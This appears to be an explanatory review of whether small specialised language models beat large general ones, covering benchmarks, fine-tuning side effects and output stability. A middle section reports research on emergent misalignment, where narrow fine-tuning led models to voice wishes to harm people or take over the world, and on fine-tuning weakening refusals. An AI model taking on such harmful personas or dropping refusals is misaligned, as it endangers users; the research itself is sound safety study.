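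They scored the tags with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's tags that are right) and recall (the share of the correct tags that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

RegGenome's model had an average F1 score of 0.58 on the detailed categories, and the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.42. The averages give more weight to categories with more tags. The 38% gain that the university announced is relative to Gemini's score, and the absolute difference is 0.16. On the broad categories, the scores were 0.79 and 0.69.

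The specialised model still left a lot of work for a human reviewer. With every tag counted equally, its precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.58, so it found about 750 of the 1,288 correct tags. It missed about 540 and added about 440 wrong ones. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop give precision and recall only for their own model, so readers cannot tell whether the general models missed more tags or added more wrong ones.

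The original Mistral model, which is the same size, scored 0.31, so the gain from fine-tuning reflects scope rather than size. RegGenome also trained a version on its other sets of regulatory categories and tested it on the unseen anti-money-laundering set. This version scored 0.38, better than the original Mistral model but worse than four of the six providers' models. Specialised training therefore gave less of an advantage when the categories changed, even within financial regulation.

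The fine-tuned model may owe part of its 16-point lead to having learned how RegGenome's analysts apply tags. The prompt contained a definition of every tag and an instruction to choose tags that fit a provision's main purpose "as interpreted by the analysts". It included no tagged pages, so only the fine-tuned model had seen examples of those interpretations. Giving the general models a few dozen tagged pages would have shown how much of the gap this explained.

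The gap was wider on cryptocurrency rules, where RegGenome's model scored 0.50 and Grok-4, the best of the six, scored 0.31. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop suggest that general models were trained on decades of material on money laundering but much less on cryptocurrency. They report a 72% gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.29. The gain over Grok-4 is 61%.

The specialised model used an estimated 1/200th of the energy that Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Processing the 713 pages once took 20.6 watt-hours, which the researchers calculated from their processor's running time and power use. Google does not publish an equivalent figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they multiplied Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 watt-hours for a long prompt by 2.5 to allow for the model's reasoning. This gives 4,456 watt-hours for all the pages. Without that allowance, the specialised model would still have used about 1/86th of the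 energy, so its advantage is probably large, though its exact size is uncertain.

To measure stability, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop ran each model five times with the same prompts. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) wherever the provider allowed it. They then listed each run's F1 score for every category and compared the lists using cosine distance:

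cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

u and v are the lists from two runs, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's entries. Suppose a model scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two categories. If the scores swap places on the next run, the cosine distance is 0.2. If both scores halve instead, the distance is 0, because the model's relative strengths have not changed.

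| Model | Where it ran | F1 on detailed categories | Cosine distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegGenome (specialised) | Researchers' server | 0.58 | under 0.001 |
| Mistral 3 Instruct (its starting point) | Researchers' server | 0.31 | under 0.001 |
| Qwen 3, reasoning off | Researchers' server | 0.33 | under 0.001 |
| Qwen 3, reasoning on | Researchers' server | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Provider's server | 0.34 | under 0.001 |
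| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Provider's server | 0.40 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Provider's server | 0.42 | 0.051 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Provider's server | 0.39 | 0.086 |
| Grok-4 | Provider's server | 0.41 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5 | Provider's server | 0.31 | 0.170 |

RegGenome's model and the general model it was fine-tuned from were both far steadier than most of the providers' models. Every open model that answered without reasoning had a distance below 0.001. Fine-tuning therefore cannot explain the difference, which Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop attribute to controlling the hardware, software and seed. Switching reasoning on also made Qwen 3 vary more on the same server. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the open models on this test but had a distance of 0.023 on the cryptocurrency rules.

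The test cannot show whether fine-tuning made Mistral steadier, because both versions were too steady for it to tell them apart. Rerunning them with different seeds and a higher temperature might have revealed a difference. The measure can also miss differences between runs, since two runs that tag different pages correctly can have the same F1 score in a category. A detailed category has only about eight correct tags on average, so a single changed tag can noticeably alter its score.

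Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop also estimate that their model would get 64% more documents through a three-step workflow. Multiplying the F1 scores for broad and detailed tags, as if the two steps failed independently, gives a similar figure. But in their test a correct detailed tag automatically gives the correct broad one, so the errors overlap and multiplying the scores probably overstates the advantage. RegGenome's annotators estimated that reviewing the specialised model's tags would take 18 to 21 hours, against 24 to 27 hours for Gemini's tags and 30 to 36 hours for tagging the pages from scratch.

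### Calling software tools

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap between a small specialised model and large general ones. All four researchers work at Amazon Web Services, which sells computing services for training and running models. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a dataset for teaching models to complete requests by calling online services, such as a weather or flight database. They then tested it on 1,100 ToolBench requests.

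| Model | Parameters given in the paper | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned OPT-350M | 350 million | 77.55% |
| ToolLLaMA with depth-first search | 7 billion | 30.18% |
| ChatGPT with chain of thought | 175 billion | 26.00% |
| ToolLLaMA with chain of thought | 7 billion | 16.27% |
| Claude with chain of thought | 52 billion | 2.73% |

The general models in this contest were old. ToolBench dates from 2023, and although the paper does not name the versions of ChatGPT and Claude, their parameter counts suggest very early ones. A buyer can learn little from this win about the general models on sale in December 2025, when the paper came out.

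The general models also used a more limited search method in this comparison. ChatGPT and Claude used only chain of thought, in which a model follows a single line of reasoning. Depth-first search, which lets a model go back and try another route when one fails, nearly doubled ToolLLaMA's score.

Format probably explains another part of the gap. ToolBench requires a fixed pattern of a thought, then an action, then the input for that action, and the researchers trained their model to write this way. They say the general models struggled with the format and wrote long explanations where a precise call was needed. Claude passed only about 30 of the 1,100 requests, which may reflect its formatting more than its choice of tools. A program that forced every model to use the correct format would separate formatting ability from tool choice.

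Specialisation alone cannot explain the result, because ToolLLaMA is specialised too. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on ToolBench, although Jhandi and colleagues describe all their baselines as trained on broad, general data. The small model beat ToolLLaMA, which is 20 times its size, by 47 points. Jhandi and colleagues' argument that large models spread their parameters over irrelevant abilities does not explain why a larger model with the same specialised training did so much worse.

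The scoring is also open to doubt. ChatGPT judged whether each attempt would fulfil the request, at least four times per request, and the majority verdict counted. The calls did not have to be run, so a plausible series could pass even if a real service would have rejected it.

The paper credits the small model with "remarkable reliability" because its pass rate stayed between 74% and 80.5% across six types of request, while ChatGPT's ranged from 5% to 33%. The small model also passed 79% of requests that involved tools it had not seen in training, which is good evidence of robustness within ToolBench. However, the paper does not report how often the model succeeds on the same request twice. It also warns that the model may not work as well with other collections of tools and may need frequent retraining as services change.

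### Medical questions

The results in medicine conflict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with those from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They assessed answers to questions from their own specialties without knowing which system had written each one, and judged OpenEvidence better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

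The questions came from OpenEvidence users. An earlier study, which the paper discusses, found that general tools beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical qualities. Its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT account. Each study therefore favoured the product that supplied its questions. People may ask each tool the kinds of questions it handles well, and its developers may have tuned it to their users' questions. A fair test would draw questions from both products, or from doctors who use neither.

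Results on fixed benchmarks are also disputed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites one paper reporting that general models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and another arguing that the benchmarks were too limited to support that conclusion. The first paper and the study that used ChatGPT questions are the main evidence that a general model can now outperform specialised ones in their own domain, as GPT-4 did in finance.

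When general models graded the medical answers, their rankings often differed from the physicians', and they were too confident in their judgments. This weakens the case for relying on a single model as judge, as Jhandi and colleagues did for their tool-calling result.

A specialised medical product may itself run on general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) set out to compare the clinical system Doctorina with doctors and with general models, but Doctorina runs on four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5. One model acts as the doctor, another writes the final recommendation, and others translate or follow up, while ordinary code passes work between them. A contest between Doctorina and GPT-5 would therefore compare two ways of using general models, and would not test whether training a model on medicine helps. The researchers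 ran Doctorina four times on the same 150 cases, which would let them measure consistency as well as accuracy.

### Search, document reading and computer work

*When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), a blog article that the technical publisher O'Reilly republished, reports a few smaller examples. LiteResearcher, a 4-billion-parameter model for searching the web, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks. Another 4-billion-parameter model did better than the GPT-5 series in a few negotiations, such as agreeing a salary. Both models are small and specialised, so these results do not show which property mattered.

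Rosenblat's examples from document reading and coding are closer to cooperation than competition. The Docling models, which start at 258 million parameters, turn PDF files into text so that a company does not have to pay for a large model to read them. Terminus-4B runs terminal commands for a larger model, which reportedly loses no capability by handing over the work. Rosenblat calls large models "unpredictable" but offers no repeated runs to support this.

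He also trained a 15-million-parameter model on chess games, using his own computer, and it predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. He didn't test a general model on the same positions, so the two kinds of model can't be compared on this task. The 27% figure also doesn't measure how well the model plays.

### Matching a score without replacing a system

Matching a specialised model on a benchmark does not show that a general model can replace it. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can take over from specialised architectures and found no evidence that they can do so in general. The specialised architectures have assumptions about the data built into their design, so specialisation here means more than training on a narrower set of examples.

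The shortest route between two towns does not depend on the order in which the road links are listed. A neural network built for such data gives the same answer in any order, but a language model processes the list as text, so reordering it can change the answer. In one experiment that Rezaee cites, researchers changed only how the text described the links, and accuracy varied by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A general model could match a specialised one on a benchmark that uses a single description, and the benchmark would not reveal this lack of robustness.

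Rezaee traces apparent ties to three causes. Sometimes one system had information the other lacked, and sometimes the general model may have seen the test data during training. In other cases, something besides the language model did the important computation. When researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better.

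Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes a chess model that relies on a specialised network for its playing strength. Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model from Princeton, is rated 2697, which is in the grandmaster range. It contains a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero that is rated 2987 on its own, so the network alone would be expected to take about 84% of the points in a match against Queen. Without the network, the remaining language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The language model's role was to turn the network's judgment into a move with written reasons, which is useful but did not replace the network.

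The review also found areas where language models were competitive, such as making predictions from tables when only a handful of examples were available. Its conclusion applies less directly to tasks where the input is already ordinary text, such as tagging regulations. Rezaee chose the papers alone, and his choices agreed only moderately with those of an independent rater. He proposes a controlled experiment to measure the remaining gap.

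### What contests cannot show

The two sides in these contests rarely receive the same preparation.

| Contest | Preparation of the specialised system | Preparation of the general models | Source of the test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory documents | Training on pages that analysts had tagged | One prompt with definitions but no tagged examples | The specialised model's developer |
| Tool calling | Training on 187,542 ToolBench examples | Prompts with a single line of reasoning | ToolBench |
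| Medical questions | Extensive engineering for doctors | No prompts tuned to each model | The specialised tool's users |

Unequal preparation is reasonable if a buyer would in practice be choosing between a ready-made specialised product and a general model with a simple prompt. It becomes a problem when someone treats the result as evidence about specialisation itself. The medical comparison paper acknowledges that tuning the prompt for each general model might have improved its answers. A buyer who could afford to develop a specialised model could also afford to work on the prompts or fine-tune a larger model.

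Results also go out of date. The regulatory contest in September 2025 used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the medical comparison in June 2026 used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop argue that specialised models will keep their advantage because large providers' models vary at random, change without notice and run on different hardware. These are reasons for a company to run its own model, which could be a general one. They also argue that open models are catching up with the providers' models, but that would improve general open models as well as specialised ones built on them. Specialised models also go out of date, since they cite estimates of more than 60,000 regulatory updates a year, some of which will require new categories.

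Most of the test items came from the same source as the training data or from one product's users, so the scores apply to items of that kind. The regulatory contest gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. RegGenome's model scored 0.58 on 713 pages after training on the categories, and a version not trained on them scored 0.38 on the same pages. A company whose categories change often will probably get results closer to the lower figure until it has tagged enough new pages to retrain the model.

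None of these contests shows that specialisation makes a model steadier. The regulatory one comes closest, and a modest extension would make it a much better test. The researchers could run the fine-tuned model and the original Mistral on the same server with several seeds, then repeat the test with reworded pages. Any difference in stability would then come from the fine-tuning, because the model size, hardware and software would be the same.

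## What happens when a general model is specialised

In the regulatory contest, there was no detectable difference in stability between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from, but other before-and-after comparisons have found differences. In these comparisons, researchers train a general model further on one kind of work, then test it on that work, on unfamiliar inputs and on requests unrelated to the training. The model's size usually stays the same.

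### Why narrow training can damage other abilities

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples doesn't reward a model for keeping abilities that those examples don't use. Since different tasks share parameters, an adjustment that improves answers about contracts can also change answers about medicine.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains one way this happens. It treats a network as two parts, the lower layers, which turn an input into features such as fur or wheels in a photograph, and the last layer, which weighs those features to give an answer. Developers often keep the lower layers of an existing network, attach a new last layer and train everything together.

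Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The existing network already computes the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to learn to multiply by 2. Its multiplier starts at 0, and x₂ is zero in every training example. If developers train only the last layer, the multiplier reaches 2 and the model is right on every input. If they train the whole network in very small steps, the multiplier stops at about 1.25 and the feature becomes about 1.6x₁ + x₂. The model is still perfect on the training data, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But the x₂ part of the feature never changed, since x₂ was always zero, so the model outputs about 1.25x₂ where it should output 2x₂.

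Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and their theory suggests remedying it by training the last layer first and then the whole model. In the example, the multiplier would already be 2 when the second stage began, so there would be no error left to correct and the feature would not change.

They tested the idea on six image-classification tasks, with ten further test sets whose images differed from the training images. In one task, networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings.

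| Layers trained | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training all layers was about two points more accurate on familiar images than training only the last layer, but about seven points less accurate on shifted ones. Stopping the training early did not close the gap on shifted images. Even when the researchers used those images to choose the stopping point, which a developer could not normally do, training all layers reached 61.3% accuracy on them, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

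The loss depends on the test images and the quality of the original network. Training all layers did better than the lighter method, at 92.3% against 82.7%, on new images collected in nearly the same way as the old ones. It also did better when the original network was poor, because there was less worth preserving. Both methods specialise the network, so the table compares light and heavy specialisation.

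### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did include the unspecialised model. They used CLIP, a general model from OpenAI that learned from images and captions on the web and can sort photographs into named categories without further training. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and then averaged each parameter with its original value:

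averaged parameters = (1 − α) × original + α × fine-tuned

Setting α = 0.5 gives the two versions equal weight. The researchers tested each version on ImageNet and on five related sets, including drawings, household objects in odd positions and photographs that are hard to classify. The last column is shifted accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | Ratio |
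|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% | 0.96 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% | 0.85 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 0.80 |
| Original and fully fine-tuned, averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% | 0.89 |

Full fine-tuning raised the benchmark score by almost ten points but lowered accuracy across the five shifted test sets by almost five. The fine-tuned model improved on only one of those sets, a new collection that closely imitates ImageNet. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models produced a model that scored higher than either on both measures and needed no extra computation in use.

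Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a model that differed only in learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Their ImageNet scores were 0.3 points apart, but their accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. A developer comparing only the ImageNet scores would have almost no way to tell which version had lost more robustness in fine-tuning.

They limited their claim to image classification, and averaging has worked less well elsewhere. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) applied it to object detectors, which locate and name objects in pictures. Narrow fine-tuning had made the detectors worse at handling objects outside their new vocabulary. Giving the original model about a quarter of the weight restored some of this ability but lowered the task score by about one point. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study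 of speech recognition for a language with little training data, errors on the main test rose steadily as the researchers gave the original model more weight. That result doesn't settle whether averaging helped with unfamiliar speech, for which they kept a separate dataset.

Averaging can work in language models too. Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one, but *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found no sharp rise in error on the path between base language models and further-trained versions of them. This does not guarantee that averaging will produce a better model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested averaging on reward models, which score other models' answers. Keeping 75% of the fine-tuned change helped a Llama model somewhat. Smaller shares made it much worse on both the data it had trained on and new data, and the damage was greater for a Qwen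 model.

### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including stated wishes to hurt people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

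The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) note that Betley's group reported about 20% on eight questions picked because the answers were interesting, and about 6% on the 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and used another model to score how the tested models finished them. To separate the effect of bad code from that of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a matching model trained on secure code.

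GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) and Qwen3 (235 billion) became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in only one run. Larger models were generally more affected, with a correlation of 0.67, though the models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the pattern. In this respect, a small general model may be safer to specialise than a large one.

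Other training data weakens that advantage. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four subjects, each with a harmful and a harmless set of answers. They then asked general questions, and a judge model marked each reply as misaligned, incoherent or neither. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% of replies were misaligned and 1.1% were incoherent.

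| Subject of training | Misaligned after harmless training | Incoherent after harmless training | Misaligned after harmful training | Incoherent after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| Legal advice | 0.3% | 5.5% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Medical advice | 0.0% | 0.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| Security advice | 0.1% | 9.6% | 26.3% | 19.4% |

Training on bad code barely affected this small model, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's result, but training on bad advice affected it severely. When they trained their own models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, although the larger ones still changed most. They point out that medical advice and their test sentences both concern people's safety, so the effect didn't have to generalise as far.

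Later work has found the effect in many other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that 26.8% of answers to questions outside the training domain were misaligned after training on bad medical examples, 34.5% after bad financial examples and 27.3% after bad sports examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 training datasets reported to cause the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found it after reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own attempts.

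Training a model to be harmful in one subject can make it harmful in general. One explanation, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, is that becoming harmful in general requires a smaller change to the parameters than becoming harmful in one subject only, so training finds the general solution first. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that bad training of four open models strengthened internal patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single pattern in an untouched model could make up to 62% of its answers misaligned, which is good evidence that the patterns are a cause of misalignment.

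How far a trained habit spreads also depends on the instructions used in training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, while keeping the training examples the same. Across four behaviours and two models, the habit spread less when the system prompt used in training described a character further from the model's usual one. A specialised model may therefore behave differently after someone edits its system prompt.

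### Side effects of harmless training

Most companies fine-tune on correct examples, so the harmless columns in the table above describe their situation better. Misaligned answers stayed rare, but incoherent ones became five to ten times as common after every kind of harmless training except medical, one of the four tested. The figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that a model specialised on good data can become less dependable outside its subject without becoming malicious.

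Harmless training data is also hard to define in advance. In *Position* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one model on unpopular tastes in art and another on a liking for toilet humour. Among coherent answers to general questions, 5.9% of the first model's and 4.5% of the second's were misaligned, about the same as after training on insecure code. Nearly a quarter of the first model's 1,200 answers were too incoherent to count.

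Fine-tuning can have good side effects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on true statements made models more accurate on new questions.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found that specialisation can lower or raise a model's score on TruthfulQA. Paramkusham, an independent researcher, fine-tuned three small general models separately on healthcare, legal and financial data and tested them before and after. The score was the share of probability a model gave to the true answers. Google's Gemma 2, with 2.6 billion parameters, fell from 53.1% to 46.2% after healthcare training and to 47.5% after financial training, but lost less than a point after legal training. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1.2 billion, fell by 2.6 points after healthcare training and gained about 2 points after legal or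 financial training. The third model, TinyLlama, hardly changed. *PhantomBench* found a similar split between Gemma and Mistral models.

Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning also tends to weaken these refusals, even when the data is harmless. Paramkusham gave each model 200 harmful requests and measured the share of replies that did not refuse. For Gemma, this share rose from 1.5% to 11.8% after healthcare training. Across Gemma and Llama, it rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. TinyLlama, a small model, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning.

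These measurements depend heavily on how they are made. An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama stopped refusing about 70% of the requests after legal training. The program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the fine-tuned model had started writing curly ones, so it missed many refusals. The corrected figure was 10.2%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning changed with the choice of safety test and judge. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but any single figure for its size is unreliable.

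### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last one that behaved no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 steps in one run. OpenAI does not provide saved copies of GPT-4o, so they instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

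Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after only 39% of the task learning on average, and no affected model could keep 90% of that learning while staying aligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found none that improved behaviour elsewhere without fitting the task less well. When early stopping does work, it may be mainly because the model fits the task slightly less well.

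Kaczér and colleagues compared remedies that a company offering fine-tuning could apply during training:

- A penalty for drift adds to the error whenever the model's word probabilities move away from the original model's.
- Preventive steering adds an internal pattern linked to malice while the model trains, so that the parameters have no need to move that way, and removes it afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is malicious, so that the bad examples fit the instruction. The instruction is absent in normal use.
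- Mixed-in examples add 5% of ordinary helpful answers, which the researchers selected because misaligned models found them unlikely.

The first two result columns in the table below give averages across the four harmful subjects. The other columns show success on harmless tasks: questions in Faroese, algebra with the meanings of the usual symbols swapped, and school maths after reinforcement learning.

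| Remedy | Misaligned answers outside the subject | Incoherent answers outside the subject | Faroese questions | Swapped symbols | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 41.6% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| Penalty for drift | 1.6% | 1.3% | 44.6% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 48.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 43.0% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
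| Mixed-in examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 40.3% | 36.1% | 91.3% |

The penalty for drift kept the model most coherent, but it stopped the model from learning swapped symbols at all, because that task requires large changes from the original behaviour. Preventive steering did no harm in ordinary fine-tuning but made reinforcement learning fail, leaving the model worse at maths than before it trained (66.3%). Kaczér and colleagues prefer mixed-in examples because they lowered misalignment without clearly harming performance on any task. However, the mixed-in examples left most of the incoherence, and the maths test used randomly chosen examples, not selected ones. Except in the maths test, each figure comes from one run, so differences of a few points may be noise.

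Inoculation was more effective in a 32-billion-parameter model, but it can leave the behaviour dormant. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes misalignment returning when a system prompt resembled the one used in training. Mixing in examples of a model reporting on itself worked better in that paper. If these examples make up a third of the training set, they increase its size by 50%, while inoculation adds no examples.

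Paramkusham tried three remedies on the small models, and none reduced harmful replies from the two models that had refused most requests beforehand. One had no effect because the model learned almost nothing from it. Another mixed in conversations from a safety dataset, which raised the share of harmful requests answered by 9.6 points on average. Most of those conversations showed a helpful assistant answering a question, so the models learned to comply more than to refuse. The third combined the domain training with separate safety training. It nearly preserved the refusal rate but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 3.8 points.

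*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse emergent misalignment, even when that data is unrelated to safety.

### Consistency, format and confidence

The side effects described so far mostly concern requests outside the narrow task. A buyer who uses a specialised model only for that task may care more about whether it gives the same result each time. There is less evidence on this, but it is more favourable to specialisation.

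*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on mathematical reasoning. Copies saved late in training were more likely to succeed on the first attempt, while earlier copies produced more varied solutions. This supports the premise that training on one kind of solution makes a model vary less. The researchers regarded the lost variety as a defect, because a model that tries different approaches is more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. To recover it, they averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. A company that wants the same answer every time might prefer the late copy without averaging. Comparing pass^k for the late copy and the averaged model over repeated runs would show whether that choice was right.

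Two training runs can produce models that score similarly on the domain task but behave differently elsewhere. Paramkusham trained each configuration three times, changing only the seed. The error on the domain task barely changed, but the three Gemma models trained on the financial data with one remedy answered 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the harmful requests. Without any remedy, the models differed by at most 8 points. A company that retrains its specialised model every quarter could therefore change the model's behaviour without noticing any change in its task score.

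Fine-tuning can teach a format, as the tool-calling contest suggested. Kaczér and colleagues' Faroese test required the model to copy the answer from a passage and gave credit only for an exact match. Qwen2.5 scored 0% before fine-tuning and 41.6% after. Some of that gain must come from better Faroese, but a score of exactly zero on a copying task suggests that the original model was also answering in the wrong form. Fine-tuning did not help when the model already knew both the task and the format. In algebra with the usual symbols, for example, the score fell from 40.8% to 37.0%.

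Evidence on confidence is indirect. Wortsman and colleagues measured the gap between each classifier's first and second choices. The gap was larger for the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet, but larger for the original on shifted images. If that pattern holds in language models, low confidence could warn users that a request lies outside a specialised model's subject. Paramkusham calls the TruthfulQA score "factual calibration", but the score does not involve stated confidence, so those results do not show whether fine-tuning makes failures easier to predict.

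### Adapters, distillation and retrieval

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. A low-rank adapter leaves them all frozen and trains two thin tables of numbers, A and B, whose product the software adds to each large table W:

adapted table = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 2,000 by 2,000 table of numbers and an adapter of rank 16, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Paramkusham's adapters amounted to between 0.24% and 0.41% of each model's parameters and needed only a consumer graphics card.

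Schreiber and Goldstein, Kaczér and colleagues, and Paramkusham all used adapters, so even this small a change can have side effects. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work that produced emergent misalignment in a model of 0.5 billion parameters with an adapter of rank 1. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found that halving the rank of its adapters did not balance performance on familiar and unfamiliar data as well as its own method did. The main benefit of an adapter is that software can switch it off for requests outside the subject and get the original model back exactly, provided that something reliably detects those requests.

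Combining adapters can make a model less safe. Paramkusham first merged a safety adapter with each domain adapter using a shortcut that distorted their sum, and the rate of harmful replies from Gemma and Llama rose by 9.1 points. Merging the same adapters correctly reduced the rise to 1.3 points.

Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another, so it tends to change size and scope together. The new model may also inherit traits beyond the intended skill. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which misalignment passed from one model to another in this way, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* notes that traits can pass through data that contain no explicit examples of them. Developers therefore have to check the conduct of the model that wrote the training text, as well as checking the text for bad answers.

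Retrieval gives a model documents to read without changing its parameters, so it can't distort features or weaken refusals as training can, and the model's behaviour on other requests stays the same. Text in the prompt can still affect behaviour, though. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a study in which models that read harmful medical or security examples in their prompts, without any training, gave misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. The effect ends when the examples are removed from the prompt, whereas the effect of fine-tuning persists in every conversation.

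Retrieval supplies facts more easily than skills. A retrieved document can give a model the requirements of a regulation, but Qwen2.5 needed thousands of examples to learn to work with swapped symbols.

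## Evidence from models in use

The experiments described so far mostly kept the software and the model version fixed. A company that uses a model often shares a server with other customers, receives updates it did not request, and gives the model data unlike the data its developer used. Any of these can change how steadily a model behaves, whatever its size or scope.

### The IBM finance study

A bank may have to show a regulator that the same input still gives the same output months or years after a decision. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five general models against that requirement. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the five, Granite. They gave each model three tasks:

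- answering questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan from passages that software retrieved
- writing a client summary in a fixed format with a set legal disclaimer
- turning a request in plain English into a database query

They ran each of three tasks on five models, 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 30 conditions and 480 runs. Two outputs counted as identical only if their text matched exactly. The table gives the share of identical outputs. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, and watsonx.ai is IBM's cloud service.

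| Model | Where it ran | Annual reports | Client summaries | Database queries | Annual reports at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ollama | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Granite 3 8B | watsonx.ai | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | watsonx.ai | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
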